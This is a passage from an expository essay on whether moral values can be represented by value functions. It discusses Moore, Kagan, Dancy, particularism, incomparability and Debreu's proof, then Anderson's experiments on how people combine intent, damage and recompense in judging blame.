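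The painting is weaker evidence than it looks, because if only the ranking of the four possibilities matters (neither part, the painting alone, awareness alone, both), we can replace 50 with 2 without changing the order, and the values then add up. Moore therefore has to assume that it is meaningful to say how much better the whole is, as he does when he calls some wholes "immensely" more valuable than their parts. Punishment, which he discusses later in the book, is a better example for his purpose. People who believe in retribution think that pain makes a situation worse if the sufferer is innocent and better if he is guilty. No rescaling that preserves the ranking can remove this reversal, but the example will not persuade anyone who rejects retribution.

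*The Significance of Value Additivity* gives more familiar examples, including tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish and mediocre footballers who coordinate well enough to beat a team of brilliant individualists. These examples are easy to accept, but people value a football team largely for its results, whereas Moore was writing about things good in themselves. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, asks how the value of a life depends on the value of its days. The simplest answer is that the life's value is the sum of the values of its days. Anyone who thinks a life that steadily improves is better than one with the same days in reverse order must reject this answer or add improvement as a further attribute.

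Adding an attribute is also the most natural general reply to Moore. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, defends the view that a thing's total goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features, provided we start from the features that have value in their own right. A defender of this view can treat "enjoying something beautiful" as one such feature and deny that bare awareness is a separate item to add. This is sensible for enjoyment, but the view becomes empty if we add a feature every time the sum fails. Ten yes-or-no attributes form 1,023 combinations of one or more, and if each combination can have its own value, a sum can reproduce any ratings of the 1,024 possible options.

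Moore's method for finding the value of a part, which is to ask how good it would be if it existed entirely by itself, is also questionable. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* examines this method of isolation and casts doubt on his principle. One difficulty is that awareness is always awareness of something, so nobody can judge its value alone. We can judge the whole experience, but the value of 1 for bare awareness is a guess.

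### Kagan and the additive fallacy

Philosophers often test whether an attribute matters by comparing two imaginary cases that differ only in that attribute. In a famous pair that James Rachels published in 1975, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to inherit money. Jones intends to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Rachels expected readers to find Jones just as bad as Smith, and he inferred that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

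Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, calls this a contrast argument. It begins with two cases that match in motive, outcome and everything else except that one man kills and the other lets die. If the two acts are equally wrong, the difference between killing and letting die had no effect in this pair. The argument then concludes that it has no effect anywhere. That last step requires an assumption. Let c stand for everything else about a case. Then

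v(killing, c) – v(letting die, c)

must be the same for every c. An additive function guarantees this, but many other functions don't. Rachels's opponents rely on the same assumption when they find a pair in which killing does seem worse and conclude that it is always worse.

Kagan argues that an attribute can matter in some cases and make no difference in others. In one of his examples, a woman acting in self-defence can escape a murderer either by pushing him into a pit or by not warning him that he is about to fall into one. Many people think she may do either and that neither is worse. They may also think that pushing an innocent person into a pit is much worse than failing to warn him.

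We can reproduce these judgements by multiplying. For example, a death could count for 10 units of wrongness, multiplied by 3 if the agent kills the victim and by 1 if she lets him die, then by 1 if he is innocent and by 0 if he is attacking her.

| Victim | Letting die | Killing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent person | 10 × 1 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 3 × 1 = 30 | 20 |
| Attacker | 10 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 10 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

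An additive function would give the same difference in both rows. Someone who ran a contrast argument on the attacker alone would conclude that killing is never worse than letting die, which is false according to the function that produced the table. So Kagan's argument counts against additivity and careless use of contrast cases, but not against value functions in general.

The ranking in the table is not additive because one multiplier is zero. If harming an attacker were instead slightly wrong, with a multiplier of 0.1, the wrongness of the four acts would be 10, 30, 1 and 3. The logarithms of these numbers (to base 10) are about 1, 1.48, 0 and 0.48, so killing would add 0.48 in both rows and the ranking would be additive. With positive multipliers, an attribute that makes acts worse in one case makes them worse in every case, so contrast arguments can still show whether the attribute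 matters, though not how much. With a multiplier of zero, they can't show whether it matters unless someone repeats them in several different settings.

A defender of additivity might reply that Kagan has picked the wrong attribute. The right one may be killing someone who has a right not to be killed, a right that an attacker has lost. That attribute is absent in the self-defence case, so its weight can stay the same in every case. This account of self-defence is plausible, but it weakens the contrast method in another way, because philosophers would have to know the correct attribute before they could test it. Readers may also rate Rachels's two men equally only because both behave badly enough to reach the bottom of the scale.

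### Reasons that change sides

Multiplying an attribute's effect by a positive number can change its size but not its direction. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that the direction can change too. Under his holism about reasons, a fact that is a reason for an act in one case may be irrelevant in another and a reason against it in a third. For example, the fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but it can count in favour of the act for someone who wants to protest against a law that interferes in people's private lives.

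This is a stronger claim than Kagan needs, but it is still compatible with a formula. Let L be 1 if an act is illegal and 0 if not, and let P be 1 if the law in question interferes in private life. The function

v = –2L + 3LP

gives an illegal act –2 normally and +1 when the law is intrusive. The judgements cross, like Clara's ratings of the rescues, so no rescaling can make them additive. Holism therefore rules out additive functions, multiplicative functions with positive scores, and lexical rules that always rank the levels of an attribute in the same order. It permits functions with interactions.

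Dancy and other particularists also tend to deny that any finite set of exceptionless principles specifies which acts are right. This is separate from the claim that reasons can change sides. Joseph Raz and Roger Crisp have accepted that no such set exists while arguing against reasons that change sides, and one can also believe that reasons change sides according to a short rule, as they do in the formula above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests Aristotle as a forefather of particularism, because he thought that moral generalisations hold only for the most part and warned against expecting too much exactness in ethics. His version is a limited threat to value functions, because a formula that is right for the most part could still be useful.

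### Whether moral concepts have a shape

The British philosopher John McDowell raised a potentially more serious objection in 1981. He doubted that the acts people call kind, for instance, have anything in common that we could describe without moral vocabulary. An outsider who knew every past use of the word "kind" but did not share the concerns behind it might then be unable to apply it to a new case. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, calls this the shapeless thesis: the actions a moral concept correctly applies to have no natural commonality, or shape.

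If value is shapeless in this sense, supervenience still guarantees that a value function exists, but only as an endless table of separate cases. No finite formula in non-moral terms could replace the table, even one that includes interactions between attributes, because such a formula would be a non-moral pattern uniting the cases, and shapelessness means there is no such pattern.

Much of the discussion concerns thick concepts, such as cruelty or courage, which both describe an act and evaluate it. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks such a concept can't be separated into a description and an evaluation must also accept shapelessness, along with a radical form of holism and particularism. If Roberts is right and cruelty can't be separated in this way, nobody can write a formula for it by first listing the non-moral attributes that make acts cruel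 and then attaching a negative weight.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, point out that descriptive information strongly affects moral judgement. We may judge an act wrong because it breaks a promise, then judge it right when we learn that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life. If we then learn that many more people died as a result, we judge it wrong again. Their main objection to shapelessness concerns how anyone learns moral words. A child hears people call a limited number of acts wrong and then applies the word, mostly correctly, to new acts. If wrong acts followed no pattern, the examples she heard would give her no basis for doing this. They also hold that a word applies to things because of how those things are, so a word that applied to acts with nothing in common would apply for no reason.

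A particularist can answer that what wrong acts have in common is their wrongness, and that a child learns to recognise this without being able to define it in other terms. Tsu notes in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that philosophers have spent lifetimes looking for necessary and sufficient conditions for knowledge, truth and probability without finding any that are widely accepted. People still learn to use those words. Tsu concludes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have no compelling argument against shapelessness and that particularists have some good reason to believe it.

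The comparison with knowledge and truth helps the particularist less than it seems to, because it shows that people can follow a pattern they can't state, but doesn't show that there is no pattern. The child still has to detect wrongness from something she sees or hears about the act. Her brain is finite, so some finite procedure must lead her from what she notices to what she judges, even if it involves thousands of attributes and nobody could write it out. However, this argument concerns the values people attribute to acts, while McDowell was writing about the correct use of moral concepts, which might go beyond anything a particular brain can do.

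In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that general factors, not specific to evaluation, can explain why descriptive classifications seem unable to capture evaluative ones. If so, writing a value function is difficult in the same way as defining many ordinary words. The difficulty is also smaller in a narrow field, where a few attributes might predict quite well which division of a cake five children will call fair, even if nothing unites all fair acts. A particularist should expect the same formula to fail for wages or inheritance, and an investigator can test this.

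### Incomparability and the small improvement

All the functions discussed so far, including the endless table, give each option a number. For any two numbers, either one is greater or they are equal. So if two options are neither equally good nor one better than the other, no numerical value function can represent them correctly.

The main argument that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as another appears in Joseph Raz's 1986 work and in Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). One of Chang's examples compares a career in accounting with a career in skydiving. Suppose that, for a particular person, neither is better than the other. Now add a small improvement to the accounting job, such as an extra £100 a year. The improved job is better than the original accounting job, but it still doesn't seem better than skydiving. If the original careers were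 equally good, the improved job would have to be better than skydiving. For a value function V, V(accounting) = V(skydiving) and V(improved accounting) > V(accounting) together imply V(improved accounting) > V(skydiving). So the original careers are not equally good either, and none of the three usual relations holds between them.

Raz concludes that the careers are incomparable. Chang thinks this follows only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways in which two things can compare. She proposes a fourth relation, parity, and says that the careers are "on a par". Boot agrees with Raz that the argument supports incomparability. A single number per option can't express either parity or incomparability, so their disagreement makes little difference here.

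The premise that neither career is better is easier to doubt. Perhaps one is better and the person doesn't know which, since she can't foresee forty years of either. The small raise would then leave her undecided because it is too small to overcome her ignorance. Chang replies with cases in which ignorance seems unlikely, such as whether coffee or tea tastes better to you now. You may find neither better, and making the coffee slightly more fragrant may not change that. This reply works well for tastes, where a person's own reaction is nearly all there is to know. It is less convincing for careers or public policies, where there is always much more to find out.

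Another possibility is that "better" is vague, so it is indeterminate whether accounting is better than skydiving, just as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. This explanation still supports at most a range of numbers, each an acceptable way of making the comparison precise, rather than a single number.

### A complete ranking without a value function

A numerical function can also fail to represent a ranking in which all options are comparable. Suppose a rescuer follows a lexical rule: she ranks options by the chance of saving a life and considers a promise only when those chances are exactly equal. Her ranking is complete and transitive, but Debreu proved in 1954 that no real-valued function can represent a lexical ranking of two continuous attributes.

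Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* gives a short version of the proof. Let (a, x) be an option, where a is the level of the more important attribute and can be any real number, and x is the level of the other. Suppose, for contradiction, that some function u represents the ranking.

1. Take any level a. The option (a, 2) is better than (a, 1), so u(a, 2) > u(a, 1). There is therefore a gap on the number line between these two values.
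2. Take any higher level b. The option (b, 1) is better than (a, 2), because the first attribute has priority, so u(b, 1) > u(a, 2). The gap for b therefore lies entirely above the gap for a, and no two gaps overlap.
3. Every gap on the number line contains a rational number (a fraction of two whole numbers). Choose one from each gap. Since the gaps don't overlap, different levels of a receive different fractions.
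4. This assigns a separate fraction to every real number. But one can list all the fractions in a sequence, while no sequence contains all the real numbers, so there aren't enough fractions. The function u can't exist.

The proof uses only two levels of the less important attribute, so it applies to the rescuer if her chance of saving the life can be any number from 0 to 1 and the promise is either broken (1) or kept (2). However u combines the attributes, it would need a separate gap on the number line for every possible chance, and the line cannot contain that many separate gaps. The proof therefore rules out multiplicative functions and functions with interactions as well as sums.

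People sometimes adopt a lexical rule when a weaker one would be enough. Someone may think that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out that such a discontinuity can be compatible with precise cardinal measurement. For example, suppose n headaches have a badness of 10n/(n + 1). One headache scores 5, nine score 9, and no number of them reaches 10. If a death scores 100, headaches never outweigh it, even though every amount of harm is measured by an ordinary number. An odd consequence of this function is that the billionth headache adds almost no badness.

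### Coarser scales, several numbers and partial orders

One reply to Debreu is that real attributes don't vary continuously, at least as far as anyone can measure them. If the rescuer knows her chances only to the nearest percentage point, there are 101 chances and 202 options, and a finite complete ranking always has a value function. In this case an additive one will do. Let p be the chance in percentage points and k be 1 if she keeps the promise and 0 if she breaks it. Then

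u = 2p + k

reproduces the lexical ranking exactly, because one extra point of chance is always worth more than the promise. Even infinitely many levels would cause no difficulty if one could put them in a list, as one can with fractions.

This reply works mathematically, but the additive formula and the lexical rule disagree again when the chance is measured in smaller steps. The formula gives 101 to a 50% chance with the promise kept and 100.6 to a 50.3% chance with it broken, so it ranks the first option higher, while the lexical rule ranks the second higher. Multiplying p by 20 instead of 2 would fix this for tenths of a point, but hundredths would then cause the same problem. A finite scale also doesn't resolve incomparability, since the choice between accounting and skydiving already involves only two options.

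Another reply is to give each option several numbers. The rescuer's ranking needs two, one for the chance and one for the promise, with an instruction to compare the chances first. Mathematicians can also add infinitely small quantities to the number system and treat the promise as one of them. *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, a note for finance researchers, states that orderings in general may need uncountably many numbers, more than an infinite list can hold. A short list is enough for the lexical rules that moralists actually propose. The more serious problem is that exact ties almost never happen when chances vary continuously, so a rescuer who follows the rule will almost never take the promise into account. Many people who say that life has absolute priority would be unhappy with this result, which suggests that they actually give life a very large weight.

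The most promising reply to incomparability is to give up a complete ranking and keep a partial one. We can use several value functions and call one option better than another only if every function scores it higher. Suppose one function gives accounting 6 and skydiving 5, and another gives accounting 5 and skydiving 7. Neither career scores higher on both functions, so neither is better. A small raise that adds 0.2 to both accounting scores doesn't change this, which is the pattern in the small improvement argument. A large raise that adds 3 makes the scores 9 against 5 and 8 against 7, so accounting becomes better.

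Using more than one value function keeps most of what is useful about value functions without assuming a single scale. However, it does not determine which option is better when the functions rank the options differently. That may accurately describe a person's values, but a health service that has to decide which of two treatments to fund needs a further rule for those cases.

### Dietrich and List's two-part representation

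Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, offer a way of writing down a moral theory that requires neither addition nor numbers. They represent a theory by stating which properties (their word for attributes) matter in each context, and how bundles of those properties rank. A context is the situation in which someone chooses, including the options open to her. For option x in context K, take all its properties, keep the ones that count in K, and call the resulting bundle N(x, K). Then

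x is permissible in K exactly when N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every available option y,

where S ⊵ T means that bundle S at least weakly outweighs bundle T. They impose no initial restrictions on this relation, so it may leave some bundles incomparable, and it may be lexical.

An option can have a property in itself or only in relation to the alternatives. Dietrich and List illustrate this with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite guest never takes the biggest piece of cake on offer. Offered a big, a medium and a small piece, she may take the medium or the small one. If the big piece has gone, she may take only the small one. No ranking of the three pieces fits both cases, because the medium and small pieces would have to tie in the first and the small one would have to be better in the second. Counting "is the biggest piece available" as a property removes the difficulty. Schwarz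 remarks about a similar case with a biscuit that politeness isn't an intrinsic property of the thing one takes.

Relational properties can also explain preferences that seem circular. Dietrich and List adapt an example in the style of the philosopher Larry Temkin. One can cure a young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Suppose these produce total welfare of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000. Many people would choose the second over the first and the third over the second, but the first over the third, because it seems disrespectful to let someone die to spare others a trivial harm. No value function defined on the three options alone fits these choices. Dietrich and List add the property of being disrespectful, which helping the billions has only when curing the dying person is among the alternatives. Once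 this attribute is included, their ranking of bundles of properties is transitive. It is even additive if we subtract 20,000 from the welfare total for disrespect, since helping the billions then scores –5,000 against 5,000 for the cure.

Their framework also gives a precise test for holism. A theory is atomistic if adding the same further properties to two bundles never changes how they compare:

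S ⊵ T exactly when S ∪ U ⊵ T ∪ U,

provided that U shares no properties with S or T and that the theory can compare both pairs. Additive weighing is a special case. If the theory fails this test, it is holistic. Dancy's example of the law, which Dietrich and List quote, fails it. An act that isn't illegal normally outweighs one that is, but the comparison reverses if we add to both bundles the fact that the law in question interferes in private life.

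Dietrich and List concede to the holist that some moral theories can't be atomistic if we fix the list of admissible properties in advance. They also show that redefining the properties can always restore atomism. In the extreme case, each property, such as "being option x in context K", belongs to a single option in a single situation. Any set of verdicts then has an atomistic representation, but only because the representation lists the verdicts again in another form. Dietrich and List therefore think the distinction between atomism and holism is significant only if some standard, such as naturalness or simplicity, limits which properties we may use.

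This is a fair concession, but particular cases are still open to argument. We could replace "is illegal" with two properties, "breaks a legitimate law" (weight –2) and "defies an intrusive law" (weight +1). Dancy's example is then additive, and neither property looks artificial. A holist could object that "legitimate" and "intrusive" are already moral words, which brings back McDowell's question of whether anyone can replace them with descriptive ones. Dietrich and List's results don't answer that question. Every moral theory might have a list of convenient properties, or the endless list might be the only one that works.

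If two careers are incomparable, meaning that neither's bundle at least weakly outweighs the other's, then on Dietrich and List's main definition neither choice is permissible, and the person faces a moral dilemma. They also describe a more lenient rule, on which an option is permissible if no available alternative strictly outweighs it. Both careers are then permissible, which seems the better verdict for someone choosing a job. Both rules use the same ranking of the bundles, so choosing between the rules is a further moral decision.

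Dietrich and List warn that people's verdicts may not reveal their reasons, so a formula that matched every choice a person would ever make could still be wrong about why she made them. For example, egoism, the theory that each person should do what is best for herself, can be represented in two ways. In one, a different property matters for each person (Anna's welfare for Anna, Ben's for Ben). In the other, the same property, "the agent's own welfare", matters for everyone. Both recommend the same acts. More generally, any theory in their framework on which different properties matter in different contexts has a counterpart that gives the same verdicts using the same list of properties in every context, although that list may have to include relational properties.

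## Anderson's experiments on how people combine moral information

Kagan and Dancy argued from a few imaginary cases that moral considerations do not simply add up. Norman Anderson, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, ran experiments. He and his colleagues systematically varied the moral considerations in stories, asked people to rate the stories, and looked for the rule that produced the ratings. They also tried to work out how anyone can know that a rating scale is an interval scale, the problem raised by Ben's ratings of the four rescues.

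### From a story to a rating

Anderson's account, information integration theory, divides a judgement into three steps. Suppose someone reads that a guest deliberately broke a cheap vase. She gives each piece of information a subjective value, according to how bad she thinks deliberate damage is and how bad it is to lose a cheap vase. She combines these values into a private impression of how much blame the guest deserves. She then converts the impression into a response, such as 12 on a scale from 0 to 20. Anderson (1977), in *Note on functional measurement and data analysis*, expresses the steps as three functions:

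s = V(S), r = I(s₁, s₂, ...), R = M(r).

S is a piece of information, s its subjective value, r the private impression and R the rating. An investigator can observe only S and R. V and I together make up a value function. M can distort the ratings. For example, if a respondent avoids the top of the scale, her ratings will understate the differences between the worst acts.

The theory's main claim is about I, the rule for combining values. In *Moral Algebra of Harm and Recompense*, Hommers and Anderson hold that moral values vary enormously between people and situations, but that the rules for combining them stay largely the same and are often as simple as a sum, an average or a product.

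### Parallel lines and fans

Suppose an investigator writes nine stories in which one stamp collector ruins another's stamps. The stories cover every combination of three levels of intent and three levels of damage. A respondent rates how much blame the culprit deserves, from 0 to 20. The following ratings are invented.

| Intent | 2 stamps ruined | 6 stamps ruined | 16 stamps ruined |
|---|---|---|---|
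| Accident | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Carelessness | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| Deliberate act | 13 | 15 | 18 |

A graph of blame against damage, with one line for each row, has three parallel lines, because raising the damage from 2 stamps to 6 adds two points of blame in every row and raising it from 6 to 16 adds three.

Anderson's parallelism theorem gives conditions under which this must happen: the respondent adds the subjective values, her rating is a linear function of her private impression, and the value of each piece of information does not depend on what accompanies it. Let aᵢ be the value of intent level i and bⱼ the value of damage level j. Adding gives rᵢⱼ = c + aᵢ + bⱼ for some constant c. A linear scale gives Rᵢⱼ = p + q·rᵢⱼ, with q positive. The gap between rows i and k in column j is then

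Rᵢⱼ – Rₖⱼ = q(aᵢ – aₖ).

Since j has dropped out, the gap is the same in every column and the lines are parallel.

The theorem also implies that the row averages measure the subjective values on an interval scale. The average of row i is p + q(c + aᵢ + b̄), where b̄ is the average value of the damage, so it differs from aᵢ only in unit and starting point. The row averages in the table are about 5.3, 9.3 and 15.3. For this respondent, the step from carelessness to a deliberate act is therefore 1.5 times as large as the step from accident to carelessness, although nobody asked her to compare them.

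If people multiply the two values instead, so that rᵢⱼ = aᵢ·bⱼ, the gap between two rows is (aᵢ – aₖ)·bⱼ, which grows with the damage. With values of 1, 2 and 4 for intent and 2, 3 and 5 for damage, the accident row is 2, 3, 5, the carelessness row 4, 6, 10 and the deliberate row 8, 12, 20. The gap between the accident and deliberate rows widens from 6 to 9 to 15. If the investigator spaces the damage levels along the axis by their subjective values, the graph shows straight lines that fan out from one point.

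Looking at the lines is more informative than calculating how well a formula's predictions correlate with the ratings. Any plausible formula predicts low ratings for low values and high ratings for high ones, which is enough to produce a high correlation. The invented fan is exactly multiplicative, yet the best additive formula still correlates 0.96 with it. Anderson fitted additive formulas to real data from five perception experiments in which statistical tests had shown that the judgements were not additive, and obtained correlations between 0.964 and 0.9997.

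### Adding or averaging

Parallel lines are consistent with both adding and averaging. Someone who averages intent a and damage b with fixed weights w₁ and w₂ computes (w₁a + w₂b)/(w₁ + w₂), which is an additive formula with rescaled weights. The two rules give different results only when the amount of information changes.

Suppose you learn that one neighbour donated a kidney to a stranger, which you rate +8, and that another plays loud music at night, which you rate –4. You then learn that both water other people's plants, which you rate +2. If you add the ratings, your opinion of both neighbours rises, from 8 to 10 and from –4 to –2. If you average them with equal weights, your opinion of the noisy neighbour rises to –1, but your opinion of the donor falls to 5.

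Under averaging, the same fact raises one rating and lowers another, which no additive rule allows. This test uses only the direction of each change, so unlike the parallelism test, it works even if the ratings are only ordinal.

Averaging with fixed weights is an additive value function if every option has the same list of attributes. When the lists vary in length, someone who averages can rate a heroic act and a small kindness together lower than the heroic act alone. Averaging is a reasonable way to judge a person's character, but a poor way to judge how much good she has done.

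### Blame in adults and children

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget concluded from interviews in the 1930s that young children judge wrongdoing mainly by the damage and that older children pay more attention to intent. From the 1970s, the psychologists Leon and Surber tested this by varying intent and damage and collecting ratings. According to Hommers and Anderson, their studies supported an averaging rule for the two attributes.

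In a study that Leon published in 1980, however, some participants averaged intent and damage except when the act was an accident, in which case they ignored the damage. In the table of blame, such a person's accident row might read 3, 3, 3 while the other two rows stayed parallel. Hommers and Anderson describe this exception as fairly frequent among the youngest children and infrequent among adults, but do not say how many people made it. Leon suggested that adults may hold people responsible for accidents that more care would have prevented. In 1984 he found that mothers and their sons tended to resemble each other in whether they made the exception.

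The children who ignored accidental damage were hardly less sophisticated than the adults, since many moral philosophers would agree with them. A group average can hide people who judge this way. If two people in a group of ten ignore accidental damage and the other eight rate as in the table, the group's average accident line rises by four points instead of five, which an investigator could easily dismiss as random variation.

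Surber found another departure when her participants judged acts with good outcomes as well as harmful ones. The lines were parallel within each kind of outcome but not across the two. Hommers and Anderson explain this by giving harm more weight than benefit. Other research suggests that bad information counts for more than good, so the explanation is plausible. But a theory that lets an attribute's weight change with its level can fit many more patterns, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it.

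### The ruined stamps

In the experiments on recompense, Hommers and Anderson asked students in San Diego to imagine that another collector had ruined some of their stamps, and to mark on a 20-point scale how much he should be punished. Depending on the story, the offender had spilled a drink despite being careful, knocked over an inkpot after a warning, or poured ink on the stamps in a rage. He had ruined either two stamps or ten, and afterwards he replaced none, half or all of them. Combining these possibilities gave 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 stories. Twenty students took part in the first experiment, and 10, 18 and 10 in the next three.

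In the first experiment, the lines for intent and damage were nearly parallel. The F ratio compares the departure from parallelism with the random variation in the ratings, and should be around 1 when the underlying lines are parallel. For intent and damage it was 0.17, and 0.04 when the stories did not mention recompense. For damage and recompense, it was 15.5 and 19.5. The number of ruined stamps made a substantial difference if the offender replaced none of them, but much less if he replaced them all. Intent also mattered less after full recompense.

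The students could have produced this fan by multiplying, with full recompense cutting any punishment by the same percentage. Averaging can also produce it if fuller recompense has more weight. Suppose the two levels of damage have values 12 points apart, and intent and damage each have a weight of 1. If making no recompense has a weight of 2, the weights total 4 and the difference in damage shifts the rating by 12/4 = 3 points. If making full recompense has a weight of 4, the weights total 6 and the same difference shifts the rating by 12/6 = 2 points.

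The second experiment was meant to decide between these rules. Its ten students also judged stories that gave only one piece of information. Compared with stories that gave only the intent, adding that two stamps had been ruined raised the punishment for an accident and lowered it for a deliberate act. Averaging predicts this crossing, which could not occur if people added the information. The lines for recompense also crossed in ways that multiplication could not explain.

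Students who heard nothing about the damage may have guessed it, which could also explain the result. Hommers and Anderson reply that guessing would tend to remove the crossing, since the students would then be judging a story with damage in both cases. This is right if they guessed the same damage every time. But if they assumed that an accident had spoiled one stamp and an enraged collector had spoiled many, then learning that the true number was two would raise the first rating and lower the second, even if they always added. The comparisons involving recompense are harder to explain this way, but they come from the same ten people.

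The third experiment presented the information in three different orders. The pattern of lines stayed the same, but the average punishment changed and was highest when the students heard about intent first, then damage, then recompense. Recompense had about four times the effect of damage and twice the effect of intent, even though replacing a stamp only undoes the loss of one. Raising the larger number of ruined stamps from 10 to 16 did not make damage more important, although Hommers and Anderson had hoped it would.

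This comparison depends on the ranges tested, since recompense ran from nothing to everything while the damage stopped well short of an entire collection. Hommers and Anderson attribute the small effect of damage to its low weight in judgements of punishment, and they caution that the students may well have considered 16 ruined stamps much worse than two.

The fourth experiment helps explain why recompense mattered so much. In some stories an insurance company, rather than the offender, paid for all the stamps. Who paid made little difference after an accident, but students assigned more punishment for a careless or deliberate act if the insurer had paid. Replacing the stamps therefore seems to reduce punishment partly by repairing the loss and partly by showing remorse or costing the offender something.

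Hommers and Anderson report that the same rules held for children as young as four, and that Hommers obtained similar results with children and adults in Germany. The youngest children gave recompense even more influence, and damage less, the opposite of what Piaget's account would suggest. Some preschool children thought it better to ruin many stamps and replace half than to ruin a few and replace half. A child might judge this way by counting the stamps the offender hands over. Since more damage is normally worse, this reversal is an interaction that no rescaling can remove.

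The evidence for parallelism between intent and damage is weaker than the tiny F ratios suggest. Damage had so little effect that its two lines lay close together, which left them little room to diverge. Tests on 10 or 20 people could also have missed a moderate interaction. The graphs and tests concern averages, so they do not show how many students followed the group's rule.

### Deserved shares and restitution

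Hommers and Anderson cite 1978 studies by Anderson and Butzin in which children judged what would be a fair share for a person. The person's need affected these judgements at least as much as what the person had done. Hommers and Anderson also list fairness among the areas where psychologists have found algebraic rules like those for blame.

Whether a rule for dividing shares passes the parallelism test can depend on the scale used. Aristotle thought that fair shares should be proportional to what people deserve, so if two people's claims are A and B, the first should receive A/(A + B) of the total. Raising A from 1 to 2 to 4 increases the first person's share from 50% to 67% to 80% when B is 1, and from 20% to 33% to 50% when B is 4. If we plot these shares as two lines, the gap between them is 30 points at each end and 33 in the middle, so they are not parallel. But the ratio of the two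 people's shares is A/B, and its logarithm is log A – log B, which is additive, so the lines are parallel on that scale.

A single rating can also combine judgements that people keep separate. Hommers and Endres asked participants both how much an offender should pay back and how much additional punishment he deserved. The victim's negligence strongly affected the restitution but had almost no effect on the punishment. A formula fitted to one overall rating of what the offender deserves would give the victim's negligence a moderate weight, which would be wrong for both judgements.

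### The charge that the scale is assumed

Critics object that parallel lines show that people add only if the rating scale is linear, and that nobody can check whether it is because private impressions can't be observed. For example, if the respondent in the fan described earlier multiplied intent by damage but reported the logarithm of the result, doubling the value of intent would add the same amount to every rating, and her lines would be parallel. An investigator who assumed a linear scale would wrongly conclude that she had added the two.

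Anderson replies that he tests the rule and the linearity of the scale together, rather than assuming the scale is linear in order to test the rule. If either were wrong, the lines would generally not be parallel, so parallel lines support both. He concedes that two errors could cancel out, as they do in the logarithmic example, but treats this as only a logical possibility.

As evidence, Anderson describes an experiment in which Weiss asked people to judge the average greyness of two grey chips. They used both ordinary ratings and magnitude estimation, in which respondents choose numbers in proportion to what they perceive. Only the ratings gave parallel lines. The two sets of numbers are not linearly related, so at most one can be a linear scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who favoured magnitude estimation, objected that the task itself biased the result. Anderson dismisses this as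 ad hoc, but the experiment shows only that ratings and averaging fit together. It doesn't rule out cancelling errors, so a critic can still pair a different scale with a different rule.

In the stamp experiments, the same students, using the same scale, produced nearly parallel lines for intent and damage but a fan for damage and recompense. Taking logarithms could make the fan roughly parallel, but would also make the parallel lines converge. No single correction of this kind makes all the ratings additive, and the crossings in the second experiment would remain under any correction that preserved the order of the ratings. The critic can still deny that the ratings form an interval scale, but these results make it harder to claim that people only add.

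Anderson also allows for scales that are only ordinal. The investigator can then look for an order-preserving transformation that makes the lines parallel. This can fail, so it is still a test, because a single transformation has to work for all the combinations at once. When six people chose a rod halfway in length between two others, no such transformation made their choices additive. But Anderson warns that these transformations are so flexible that an incorrect rule may also fit well.

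Some earlier critics argued that sound measurement is impossible in psychology because the classical models of physical measurement mostly do not suit it. *Representational Measurement Theory* accepts their premise but rejects their conclusion. Additive conjoint measurement was part of the answer to these critics, and it complements Anderson's method. One of its conditions, double cancellation, requires only a ranking, so an investigator who distrusts the rating scale could still check that condition in the nine ratings of blame.

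### From short stories to a society

In these experiments, the investigators chose the attributes, described them in a few short sentences, and repeated the information so that nobody overlooked it. In ordinary life, people first have to notice what matters. A teacher who finds ink on a pupil's book does not know whether it was an accident, may be fond of one of the children involved, and may never think about recompense. Rating 18 nearly identical stories also makes the changing details obvious, which could encourage people to apply a more mechanical rule than they would use for a single case. Hommers and Anderson accept that their results need testing in more natural situations, and that the surprising influence of recompense may be specific to the stamps.

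Even if the rule generalises, the weights may not. Hommers and Anderson regard variation in values as compatible with their approach because only the rule has to stay constant. That may be enough for a psychologist studying how judgement works, but a formula for a society's values also needs weights. We can infer little about how people in San Diego would judge arson from the weights that some students there used in a case about two ruined stamps.

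Another difficulty is that averaging people's answers can produce an answer nobody considers right. If half a population thinks a thief should return what he took and the other half thinks he should return double, the average is one and a half times the loss. When Hommers asked how much restitution an offender should make, the answers clustered around several separate amounts, as if people had different ideals in mind, and the pattern differed between Americans and Germans.

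Legal scholars have nevertheless written formulas of this kind. In 1974, von Linstow proposed one with 15 variables for punishing traffic offenders, which Hommers and Anderson condense to

punishment = (culpability + damage) × recompense,

where recompense is a number between 0.8 and 1. Making amends can therefore reduce the penalty by at most a fifth. They read the German penal code of 1975 as closer to subtraction, because making amends both reduces the damage and improves the court's view of the offender. The students' ratings favour a version of the second scheme in which the weights change with the amount of recompense. Hommers and Anderson recommend similar experiments with judges to find out which rule they follow. They do not try to settle which rule judges ought to follow.

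### A moral term in economists' formulas

Economists have tested related formulas with choices that cost people money, where a respondent can't appear generous for free. They call the formula a utility function, meaning a value function that describes what someone chooses. Many older versions included only the money that each person receives. Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, review experiments that such functions can't explain and several functions that add a moral term. The economists Krupka and Weber proposed this one in 2013:

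uᵢ(a) = vᵢ(πᵢ(a)) + γᵢN(a).

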